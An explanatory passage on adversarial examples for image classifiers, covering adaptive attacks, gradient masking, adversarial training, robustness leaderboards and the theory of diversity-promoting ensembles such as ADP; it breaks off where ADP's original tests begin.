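# Ensemble diversity and mixup inference as defences against adversarial examples, and how they fare under adaptive attack

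## What are adversarial examples and adaptive attacks?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, mislabels it. The input is usually a photograph. The altered copy looks the same to a person, but a neural network that labelled the original "cat" might label the copy "truck". The best-tested defence, adversarial training, is slow and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. To reduce these drawbacks, researchers have proposed ensembles of disagreeing models, and classifiers that mix each input with other images. How well such a defence appears to work depends heavily on who attacks it and how.

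### The classifier and the attacker's budget

An image classifier takes in a list of pixel values x and puts out one raw score per class. These scores are its logits, and the class with the largest logit is its answer. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits for a picture are 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for truck. The probabilities are then about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Training also needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network is on this picture. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives to the true class y. The loss is 0.42 if the picture shows a cat and 2.3 if it shows a truck. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the picture to raise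 it.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defines an adversarial example as an altered input x′ that is close to the original x and that the classifier gets wrong. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it predict a particular one.

The perturbation budget, ε, sets how close an adversarial image must stay to the original. Most papers apply it to each colour value separately, so that no value may change by more than ε. This limits the L-infinity norm of the change, which is the size of its largest entry. Image files store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and classifiers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A budget of ε = 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move every colour value up or down by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the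 full range. This is the usual budget on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. Some papers write it as 0.031, which is slightly less than 8/255.

A three per cent change matters because the attacker can make it to every value at once, and a CIFAR image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of these values, with every weight either 0.05 or −0.05. Changing each value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the logit by about 4.8, far more than the gap between cat and truck above. Random noise of the same size typically shifts it by only about 0.09, because most of the changes cancel out. Real networks are not weighted sums, but small changes can harm them for roughly the same reason, which is that the attacker chooses the direction of every change.

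### Projected gradient descent

The gradient of the loss tells the attacker which directions those are. For each pixel value it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases, and the machinery that trains networks computes it cheaply. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack that uses it. Starting from a random point within the budget, the attacker repeats

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big)$$

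where L is the loss, α is the step size, and Proj pulls any value that has left the permitted range back to its edge.

In this example, three colour values on a scale from 0 to 255 start at 120, 60 and 254. The attacker may change each by at most 8 (the budget) and moves it by 2 at each step. After some earlier steps, the values are 127, 57 and 254, and the gradient is +0.003, −0.4 and +0.02. The attacker uses only the signs, so the first and third values go up by 2 and the second goes down by 2, which gives 129, 55 and 256. The attacker then reduces the first to 128, the most the budget allows, and the third to 255, the top of the scale. The second is within its limits and stays at 55. The attacker computes a new gradient at the new image and steps again, perhaps a hundred times or even thousands.

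When an attack uses only the sign of the gradient, a pixel with a gradient of 0.003 changes as much as one with a gradient of 0.4. A pixel whose gradient is exactly zero does not change, and many defences appear to work for this reason.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence. If the defence makes random choices, the attacker knows how it makes them but not what the outcomes will be. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's output, either the scores or just the predicted label, and has to search for adversarial examples by trial and error.

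A transfer attack needs even less access to the target model. The attacker builds adversarial examples on a different model, called a surrogate, and then tries them on the target. They are more likely to fool the target if the two models share weaknesses.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence is separate from their access to the model. An oblivious attacker does not know that a defence exists and builds the attack on the undefended model. An adaptive attacker knows the defence in full and designs the attack for it. A white-box attack can easily fail to be adaptive, for example if the attacker has all the defended model's weights but runs off-the-shelf PGD on it without checking whether PGD's loss function suits the defence.

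Even evaluations described as adaptive are often weak. Tramèr and colleagues found that the share of defences with an adaptive evaluation rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then circumvented thirteen recent defences from leading machine-learning conferences, every one they tried, with simpler attacks than those in the original papers. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without working out what the new defence required. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack.

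### Gradient masking, and two ways round it

A defence masks gradients when it leaves the attacker without a useful gradient but does nothing about the adversarial examples themselves. The simplest case takes one line of code. Multiply all the logits of the cat picture by 1,000, so that they become 2,000, 1,000 and 100. The order has not changed, so the classifier gives the same answer as before on every image, and every adversarial example still works. But the probability of "cat" is now so near 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, and the others to exactly 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

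$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

and every term in it is now zero. PGD sits still and reports a robust model.

This happens in published work. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested a CIFAR-10 network that labels 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy was 79.67% under a PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss, but 41.16% under the same kind of attack with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. For another network they tested, the two figures were 89.48% and zero.

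Large logits are only one cause of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) sort the defences that mask gradients by design into three groups: some contain steps with no usable derivative, some make random choices that distort the gradient, and some chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences from one 2018 conference, all presented as robust to white-box attacks. They found that seven relied on masking, and broke six of those completely and the seventh in part.

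They also list symptoms, the most telling of which is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. One defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the input make the network's activity jump. Croce and Hein's better gradient attack reduced accuracy against it to 32.34%, while a random search that used no gradients reduced it to 20.44%.

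Against random defences the standard answer is expectation over transformation (EOT). Write f(x, r) for the classifier's output when its random choices come out as r. The attacker cares about the average output, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so it is enough to draw the randomness n times and take the mean:

$$\nabla_x \,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x, r)\big] \approx \frac{\nabla_x f(x, r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x, r_n)}{n}$$

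Suppose the average gradient for some pixel value is +0.1, but single draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1. One draw has the right sign about 54% of the time, compared with 67% for the mean of 20 draws and 98% for the mean of 400. The only drawback of EOT for the attacker is the extra computing time. With 20 draws per step, Croce and Hein brought accuracy more than ten percentage points below the reported figure in seven of nine tests on randomised defences.

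For steps with no usable derivative, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Suppose a defence g rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the network f sees it. A tiny change to a pixel then either does nothing or causes a jump, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the rounding as normal on the way forward, to find out what the network really does with the image. On the way back, when computing the gradient, the attacker puts a smooth stand-in in place of g. Rounding hardly changes the image, so the stand-in can be as crude as "g does nothing", which gives

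$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x) \text{ evaluated at } g(x)$$

Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps. Using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes works much worse, or fails completely, because the attacker is then fooling a different model from the one that will classify the image.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training meets the problem head-on by training the network on adversarial examples. For each batch of training images, one runs PGD against the network as it currently stands, then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered images correctly. In symbols, one looks for weights θ that solve

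$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big]$$

where δ is the alteration. The inner maximum is the attack, the outer minimum the training.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from 2018 and found that this defence was one of only two that did not mask gradients. It has held up since. Its inventors reported 47.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (the share of test images that the network still labels correctly under attack), and the stronger attacks of Croce and Hein lowered that by only three percentage points.

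Adversarial training with ten PGD steps per batch requires roughly eleven forward and backward passes per weight update, compared with one in ordinary training. It also lowers clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared published robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100.

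### AutoAttack and the current records

Because many defences had been tested only weakly, Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that anyone can run without tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that divides out the scale of the logits, so multiplying them by 1,000 does not change it. The third attack searches for the smallest change to the image that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that needs no gradient. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. On 49 models with no random component, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and the difference exceeded ten points in 13 cases.

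AutoAttack was still the standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). It runs the same way against every defence, so it is not an adaptive attack, and its creators offered it as a minimum test. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) adds that AutoAttack does not show how far its result lies from the worst case, and that the ranking of defences changes with the choice of ε.

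The main leaderboard is RobustBench, which runs AutoAttack on published defences. Its maintainers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accept only models that make no random choices, have usable gradients and run no optimisation loop when classifying, arguing that other defences often only make gradient attacks harder. They also invite adaptive attacks on the entries and rank models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained, which they call the "best known" robust accuracy.

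The gap between the two columns can decide which entry ranks first. *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024) added an operation to the leading networks and reported record AutoAttack accuracies of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100. BPDA lowered both to just below the accuracies of the original networks. An earlier entry, which added a different kind of block to a robust network, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. It fell to 64.20% against adversarial examples transferred from the underlying network, which scores 66.56% on its own.

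RobustBench gave these figures in April 2026, all at ε = 8/255:

| Test set | Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Early adversarial training (2018) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | Current best (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Current best plus MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
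| CIFAR-100 | Current best (2023) | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | Current best plus MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The leaderboard records, 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.66% on CIFAR-100, belong to very large networks trained with tens or hundreds of millions of synthetic images. A small ensemble can fall short of them without being a failure, but one that reports much higher figures should arouse suspicion. The records are also changing slowly. When Bunzel surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026, its newest entry was from 2024.

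### Why a robust accuracy can only fall

Robust accuracy is the percentage of test images that a model still labels correctly under every attack tried so far. Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the model on the altered image, but a failed attack may mean either that no adversarial example exists within the budget or that the attack was not good enough to find one. Adding a new attack can therefore lower the measured robust accuracy but never raise it. Croce and colleagues demonstrate this on 50 images, of which their model labels 46 correctly before any attack. The first attack fools the model on 19 of these, leaving 27 of the 50, or 54%. The second fools it on one more, which lowers robust accuracy to 52%.

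Robust accuracy can fall much further. k-Winners-Take-All reported 52.4%. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.50%, and RobustBench now lists 7.40%, mostly because Square Attack was rerun thirty times.

All this holds for a fixed model, budget and set of test images. With a randomised defence, the result also varies from run to run, so evaluators average over several runs. Only a mathematical proof can give a lower bound on robust accuracy. One network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, has a proof that guarantees 32.24% accuracy against any attack within the budget. The best attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point.

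## Why might models that disagree resist a shared attack?

An ensemble is a group of models that classify each input together, either by averaging their probabilities or by majority vote. An attacker has to change the combined output, so if three members had different weaknesses, an image altered to fool one of them would usually fail because the other two would outweigh it. But networks trained separately in the ordinary way on the same task tend to be fooled by the same adversarial examples, which is why transfer attacks work. Researchers who build diverse ensembles hope to find out why networks share weaknesses and then train them not to.

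### Why attacks transfer

One explanation is that networks learn the same fragile patterns from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. Take two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the attacker has made the most damaging change δ that the budget allows:

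$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful non-robust feature helps predict the label on unperturbed inputs, but a small adversarial perturbation can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns such features as readily as it learns features like ears and tails.

To show that these features exist, Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person the new training set looks mislabelled, with a clear picture of a dog marked "cat". They trained a fresh network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with the right labels. It scored 63.3% when they chose the new classes at random and 43.7% when they used a fixed rule, such as relabelling every dog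 as a cat. Ordinary training gives 95.3% and guessing gives 10%. Under the fixed rule, everything a person can see in the training images points to the wrong class, so the network can only have learned the right classes from the faint patterns that the attack added.

If the fragile patterns belong to the data, any network trained on that data is likely to learn them, and an attack that exploits them will work on all of these networks. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on a relabelled set of images made by attacking a ResNet-50, a common image classifier. Attacks on the ResNet-50 transferred most often to the designs that learned most from this set. Five designs are a small sample, and shared features do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention some, constructed by Preetum Nakkiran, that do not transfer and that cannot be used to train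 a new network to classify well.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. If so, it may be hard to give each ensemble member different non-robust features without also disrupting the robust ones.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many adversarial directions two networks share. They used MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. For each image, they looked for perturbations that fooled the first network, were all at right angles to one another, and had an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) of at most 5. With a pair of simple networks, they found 44 such directions on average, of which 25 also fooled the second network. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the second network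 89% of the time. With two convolutional networks, the kind more usual for images, only about 2 directions in 15 fooled both, though random mixtures still fooled the second network 63% of the time.

They also measured the distance from each image to the decision boundary, the surface where a model's label changes. For most pairs of models and in most directions, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image. An attacker who goes slightly past the first boundary will therefore usually cross the second too.

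A third account looks at gradients. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies two conditions that help an attack to carry over: the gradients of the surrogate and the target point in similar directions, and the target's own gradient is large. Both appear in a first-order estimate. If the attacker moves the image a distance ε along the gradient of surrogate F, the loss of target G rises by about

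$$\epsilon \cdot \|\nabla_x L_G\|_2 \cdot \cos(\nabla_x L_F, \nabla_x L_G)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles). If they are orthogonal, an attack on F has no effect on G as long as the estimate holds, and several methods of training diverse ensembles aim for this. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves the corresponding formula for linear classifiers, where it is exact.

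A model can resist an attack that fools another only if the two disagree on some of the attacked images. On any set of attacked images, their error rates can differ by at most the share of images on which they disagree. If an attack makes one model wrong on every image, a second model that agrees with it on 90% of them gets at most 10% right.

### The argument from independent failures

Suppose that an altered image fools each member with probability 0.3, and that the members fail independently. A majority vote of three fails when the attack fools two of them or all three:

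$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 0.216$$

With 11 members, the attack must fool at least six, which happens about 7.8% of the time, and this figure approaches zero as more members are added. This holds only if each member is more likely to be right than wrong. If the attack fools each member with probability 0.7, a vote of 11 fails 92% of the time, so a single model would be better.

Hsu and colleagues turn this argument into two theorems. Their subject is the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose performance is within a small tolerance, typically one to three percentage points, of the best. They take an odd number k of models from it and assume that a perturbation fools each with probability at most p, where p is below one half. If the failures are independent, the majority vote fails with probability at most

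$$\Big(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\Big)^k$$

At p = 0.3 the bracketed term is 0.917, so the upper bound is 77% for three members and 38% for 11. These bounds are far above the exact figures of 21.6% and 7.8%, but they shrink exponentially as the number of members grows.

The second theorem allows weak dependence. If the correlation between any two members' failures is at most ρ, the vote fails with probability at most

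$$\frac{v}{v + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}-p\right)^2} \qquad \text{with} \qquad v = p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Here v is the largest possible variance of the share of fooled members. For p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 49% with 11 members and never falls below 34%, however many members are added. For ρ = 0.2, it never falls below 51%. The true failure rate may be much lower than these bounds, but it can also level off as members are added.

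Suppose the attack fools each member with probability 0.1 on an easy half of the images and 0.5 on a hard half. The average is still 0.3, and members still fail independently on any given image, but the vote of 11 now fails on 25% of images instead of 7.8%. It hardly ever fails on the easy half, but it fails half the time on the hard half, and adding members doesn't change that. The correlation between members is only 0.19. Real images surely differ in difficulty, so even an ensemble whose members share no training flaw would fail more often than the 7.8% expected under independence.

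The more serious problem is that p and ρ depend on the attack as much as on the models. Hsu and colleagues start from a rule that assigns a perturbation to each image, and their assumptions concern how often that perturbation fools each member of the ensemble. The theorems hold for any rule that meets these assumptions, but an attacker who can see the ensemble will look for one that breaks them.

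### An attack on the whole ensemble

The 7.8% is the chance that one particular perturbation fools the vote of 11, but even an unskilled white-box attacker can run the ensemble privately and keep trying perturbations until one works. If each attempt on an image had an independent 7.8% chance of success, 30 attempts would succeed on 91% of images. Using gradients works much better than guessing, and the attacker can average the members' gradients, just as EOT averages over random draws. This takes 11 gradient computations per step.

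A single input may fool two models even when attacks on one don't transfer to the other. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. The researchers then gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7, so that a quadratic model, but not a linear one, could identify the digit from the product of the two pixels. Both models remained easy to fool, the linear one by the usual attack and the quadratic one by flipping the sign of the two pixels, but neither attack worked on the other model. This disproved the suspicion that any two accurate but fragile models must share adversarial examples. An attacker could still fool both at once by making both changes.

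A linear example shows exactly how much further an attacker must move an image to attack every member at once. Suppose each of three members computes a margin that is positive if it classifies the image correctly and negative if it does not. On some image all three margins equal 1, and each depends on its own pixel, falling by 1 when that pixel falls by 1. The three gradients are therefore orthogonal and have the same length. Lowering the first member's pixel by 1 takes its margin to zero but leaves the others at 1, so the attack does not transfer. Lowering all three pixels by 1 takes all three margins, and therefore their average, to zero. This moves the image an L2 distance of √(1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 1.73, compared with 1 for attacking a single member.

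The same holds for K members with equal margins m and orthogonal gradients w₁, …, w_K of equal length g. One member falls at distance m/g. The average of the gradients has length g/√K, so the average margin reaches zero at

$$\frac{m}{g/\sqrt{K}} = \sqrt{K}\cdot\frac{m}{g}$$

With perfect diversity, meaning that attacks don't transfer between members at all, fooling all K members takes √K times the L2 distance needed to fool one. This factor applies to the most cautious way of combining the members, where the attacker must fool every one. A majority vote fails at a smaller distance, because the attacker needs to fool only two members out of three (a factor of 1.41) or six out of 11 (2.45).

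Most published tests use the L-infinity norm, under which the gain may vanish. In the example with three pixels, the largest change to any pixel is 1 whether the attacker targets one member or all three. An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel at once, so members that rely on different pixels do not protect one another.

Under an L-infinity constraint, an attacker with budget ε can lower a linear member's margin by ε times the L1 norm of its gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the members' gradients are nonzero on disjoint sets of pixels and have equal L1 norms, their average has that same L1 norm, so attacking the ensemble takes the same budget as attacking one member.

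Gradients that overlap everywhere do better. Suppose every entry of every gradient is either +a or −a, and the three gradients are orthogonal. Any two of them must then agree in sign on half the pixels. It follows that all three agree on a quarter of the pixels, where the average has size a, and that they split two to one on the rest, where it has size a/3. The mean size is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot a + \tfrac{3}{4}\cdot\tfrac{a}{3} = \tfrac{a}{2}$$

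which is half that of a single member, so the attacker needs twice the budget. The multiples for averaging ensembles are as follows, taking the signs in the last row to be as good as random when there are 11 members:

| Members' gradients | Norm | 3 members | 11 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | either | 1 | 1 |
| Orthogonal | L2 | 1.73 | 3.32 |
| On disjoint pixels | L-infinity | 1 | 1 |
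| Orthogonal, every entry ±a | L-infinity | 2 | about 4.1 |

Doubling the perturbation a model can withstand is useful, but ordinary networks withstand very little to begin with. *TRS* (2021), a study of transfer within ensembles, reports that PGD at ε = 0.01 reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a standard ensemble trained with AdaBoost to 2.1%. The usual budget is 0.031, so doubling such a model's resistance would still leave it well short.

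Neural networks are not linear, and joint attacks can be harder than the example implies. Hsu and colleagues tested up to ten small decision trees, picked to differ as much as possible, and searched exhaustively for changes that fooled them all at once. The trees' accuracy under attack rose with the number of trees the attack had to fool, even for the worst tree. This is evidence for diversity, but the setting favours the defender, because trees have no gradients to follow, the search takes exponential time, and an attacker facing a majority vote need not fool every tree. Hsu and colleagues do not claim that any one measure of diversity guarantees robustness against all adaptive attacks.

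### Why low gradient similarity is not enough

*TRS* contains a theorem that allows for curved models. It concerns two models F and G, an attacker limited to an L2 distance ε, and a target class t. Both models label the image correctly to begin with, and the attack succeeds only if both then answer t. The probability of this is at most

$$\frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

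as long as the denominator is positive. Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the models' average losses on unaltered images, and ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model gives to class t on any image. (One has to leave out images that really belong to class t, or ℓ_min is close to zero and the bound is empty.) B is the greatest length of either model's loss gradient, and S is the highest cosine similarity between the two gradients at any input. The last quantity, β, measures smoothness: when the image moves by a distance d, the gradient changes by at most βd. A linear function has β = 0, and a sharply curved one has a large β.

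The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the two gradients, which measures how well a single direction can work against both models. When S = 0, it equals 1/√2, the same factor as in the linear example with two members. The bound does not depend on how the attacker found the perturbation, so, unlike the independence argument, it also covers an attacker who targets both models from the start.

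Low similarity does little by itself in this formula. Going from identical gradients to orthogonal ones reduces the term in large brackets only from 2 to 1.71. If each model has an average loss of 0.05, with ℓ_min = 4, εB = 1 and βε² = 0.1, the bound is 5.3% for identical gradients and 4.6% for orthogonal ones. If the models are less smooth, so that βε² = 1.5, the bound for orthogonal gradients rises to 12.6%, and once βε² passes 2.3 the formula gives no bound.

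Two models can have gradients at right angles nearly everywhere and still be vulnerable to the same attack. Suppose their decision boundaries are shaped like saw blades, lying almost on top of each other but shifted by half the length of a full tooth. Wherever one boundary climbs at 45 degrees, the other descends at 45 degrees, so they are at right angles nearly everywhere. Yet if the teeth are tiny, an input that crosses one boundary crosses the other almost immediately. The gradient at a point shows only the slope of the tooth there, not the overall direction of the boundary. Moreover, S in the theorem is the highest similarity at any input, whereas training can only keep similarity low at and around the images it uses.

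*TRS* tests this by training an ensemble on CIFAR-10 so that its models' gradients are as close to orthogonal as possible, without encouraging smoothness. The ensemble's accuracy was 56.1% against a single-step gradient attack at ε = 0.02, but 0.0% against 50-step PGD at ε = 0.01, even lower than the AdaBoost ensemble's. The single-step attack failed because the gradient at the starting image poorly predicted the loss a short distance away, whereas PGD recomputes the gradient at each step. When the training also penalised large gradients in the neighbourhood of each image, accuracy under the same PGD attack was 50.5% at ε = 0.01 and 15.1% at ε = 0.02. Both values of ε are smaller than the usual one, so these results are better evidence for the theorem than for the defence.

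However, a companion theorem in *TRS* gives a lower bound on the rate of transfer, and this bound rises as the models become smoother and their gradients more alike. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, 2025) reports a related effect for the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a model's output can change with its input. Lowering this constant makes a single model more robust, but it also makes adversarial examples transfer more often between members of an ensemble, so the ensemble gains less robustness than its members do.

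## How does diversity-promoting training work?

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) proposed adaptive diversity promoting training (ADP), which promotes diversity in the networks' predictions rather than in their gradients. All members of an ADP ensemble learn to give the true class the highest probability, but the training loss pushes them to spread their remaining probability over different wrong classes. Pang and colleagues reasoned that, because an attack has to move the image towards some wrong class, an attack that fools one member should often fail on others that favour different wrong classes.

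### Why only the wrong classes count

Older research on ensembles aimed for members that made mistakes on different inputs, and measured diversity by those mistakes. This suits weak classifiers such as small decision trees, which make many mistakes anyway. A modern network labels nearly every training image correctly, so a loss that rewards differing errors mostly has to create new errors.

Measures that compare the members' whole predictions have a similar flaw. One such measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is built from entropy,

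$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

which is zero when a prediction puts everything on one class and greatest when it spreads evenly over all of them. The divergence is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average of their separate entropies. It is greatest when each member is certain of a different class, and then at most one of them can be right. Pang and colleagues considered this measure and rejected it, because the reward for diversity can outweigh the cross-entropy and make a wrong prediction look good to the training procedure.

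Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, later measured how diversity-promoting training affects performance on unaltered images. They trained nearly 600 ensembles with losses that reward or penalise differences between members' predictions, including those for the true class. Rewarding differences improved ensembles of very small networks, such as ResNet-8, but harmed ensembles of larger ones, such as ResNet-18. They attribute the harm to larger networks making mostly confident, correct predictions, which the reward disturbs most. This supports ADP's decision to leave the true class out, although the study did not test ADP.

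### Diversity as a squared volume

Take an image with true class y, an ensemble of K members and a task with L classes. Each member outputs L probabilities. Delete the one for y, and rescale the remaining L − 1 so that the list, treated as a vector, has length one. Put the K vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix M. Pang and colleagues define ensemble diversity as

$$\mathrm{ED} = \det(M^\top M)$$

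Each entry of MᵀM is the cosine between two members' wrong-class vectors, so the diagonal entries are 1. The determinant of MᵀM is the squared volume of the box with these vectors as edges. With two members, the box is a parallelogram and the determinant is 1 − c², where c is the cosine between its sides.

Suppose two members each spread their leftover probability evenly over three wrong classes, so that each vector has three entries of 1/√3 and zeros elsewhere. The diversity, 1 − c², is 0 if they share all three classes (c = 1), about 0.556 if they share two (c = 2/3), about 0.889 if they share one (c = 1/3), and 1, the maximum, if they share none (c = 0).

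If two of three members have identical vectors, the box is flat and the diversity is zero, whatever the third member predicts. Because probabilities cannot be negative, two vectors are orthogonal only if no wrong class gets probability from both members. The number of classes also limits the number of members. With ten classes, each vector has nine entries, so the determinant is always zero for ten or more members.

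### The training loss

The ADP regulariser, an extra term in the training loss, combines this determinant with the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction F:

$$\mathrm{ADP}_{\alpha,\beta} = \alpha \cdot H(F) + \beta \cdot \log(\mathrm{ED})$$

Training minimises the sum of the members' cross-entropies minus this term, so higher entropy and higher diversity both lower the loss. The constants α and β set the weight of each. For two members, the slope of the logarithm with respect to c is about −100 at c = 0.99 but only −0.2 at c = 0.1, so the diversity term strongly pushes apart members that almost agree but has little effect on those that already differ.

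All ensemble members train together on the same batches of images because each member's loss depends on the others' current predictions. They start from different random weights. Once a member converges, its weights stay fixed while the others continue training.

The extra work is slight, because M^⊤M has only as many rows as the ensemble has members. On CIFAR-10, a pass through the training data took 227 seconds for five members, compared with 204 without ADP. For 20 members the times were 744 and 692 seconds. (With 20 members and ten classes the determinant is zero for any predictions, so the second comparison is informative about cost and nothing else.)

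### What the loss rewards

Pang and colleagues worked out which predictions minimise this loss on a single image. They assumed that each member can output any probabilities at all, which ignores the limits on what a network can learn. Four possible sets of predictions for a picture of a cat, with three members and ten classes, show how the terms interact:

| What each of the three members predicts | Total cross-entropy | Entropy of the average | Diversity |
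|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for cat, 0.1 for each of the same three wrong classes | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 0.7 for cat, 0.033 for each of the nine wrong classes | 1.07 | 1.27 | 0 |
| 0.7 for cat, 0.1 for each of three wrong classes of its own | 1.07 | 1.27 | 1 |
| 0.9997 for cat, 0.0001 for each of three wrong classes of its own | 0.0009 | 0.003 | 1 |

The log-diversity term does nothing useful on its own. Theorem 1 covers this case, where α = 0. The last two rows then have the same diversity, but the fourth has a far lower cross-entropy and so the lower loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, while diversity depends only on the proportions among the wrong classes, because the rescaling removes their size. Training can therefore achieve low cross-entropy and high diversity together by pushing every member's probability for cat towards 1, as ordinary training does,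 and having the members disagree only in the vanishingly small probabilities that remain.

Theorem 2 covers β = 0, where only the entropy term is active. At the optimum every member gives the true class the same probability F_y, the average spreads evenly over the wrong classes, and

$$\frac{1}{F_y} = \frac{\alpha}{K}\log\frac{F_y(L-1)}{1-F_y}$$

For F_y = 0.7 with three members and ten classes, α must be about 1.41. The entropy term keeps the wrong-class probabilities from vanishing, which rules out the first row of the table. But it has the same value for the second and third rows, because their averages are identical. Its effect on the average resembles label smoothing, a common training technique in which the target for the true class is somewhat below 1 and the other classes share the rest.

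With both terms active, only the third row is left. This is Corollary 1, which applies when K divides L − 1 exactly. The wrong classes split into K equal groups, one per member, and each member gives every class in its group a probability of

$$\frac{K(1-F_y)}{L-1} = \frac{3 \times 0.3}{9} = 0.1$$

The first member might put 0.1 each on plane, car and bird, the second on deer, dog and frog, and the third on horse, ship and truck. The split can differ from one picture to the next, even between two pictures of cats, which is why the method has "adaptive" in its name. A fixed split would impose an artificial relationship on the classes.

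### What the original tests found

Pang and colleagues trained ensembles of three small image networks (ResNet-20s) with α = 2 and β = 0.5. For comparison, they trained the same ensembles with α = β = 0, which amounts to training each network separately.

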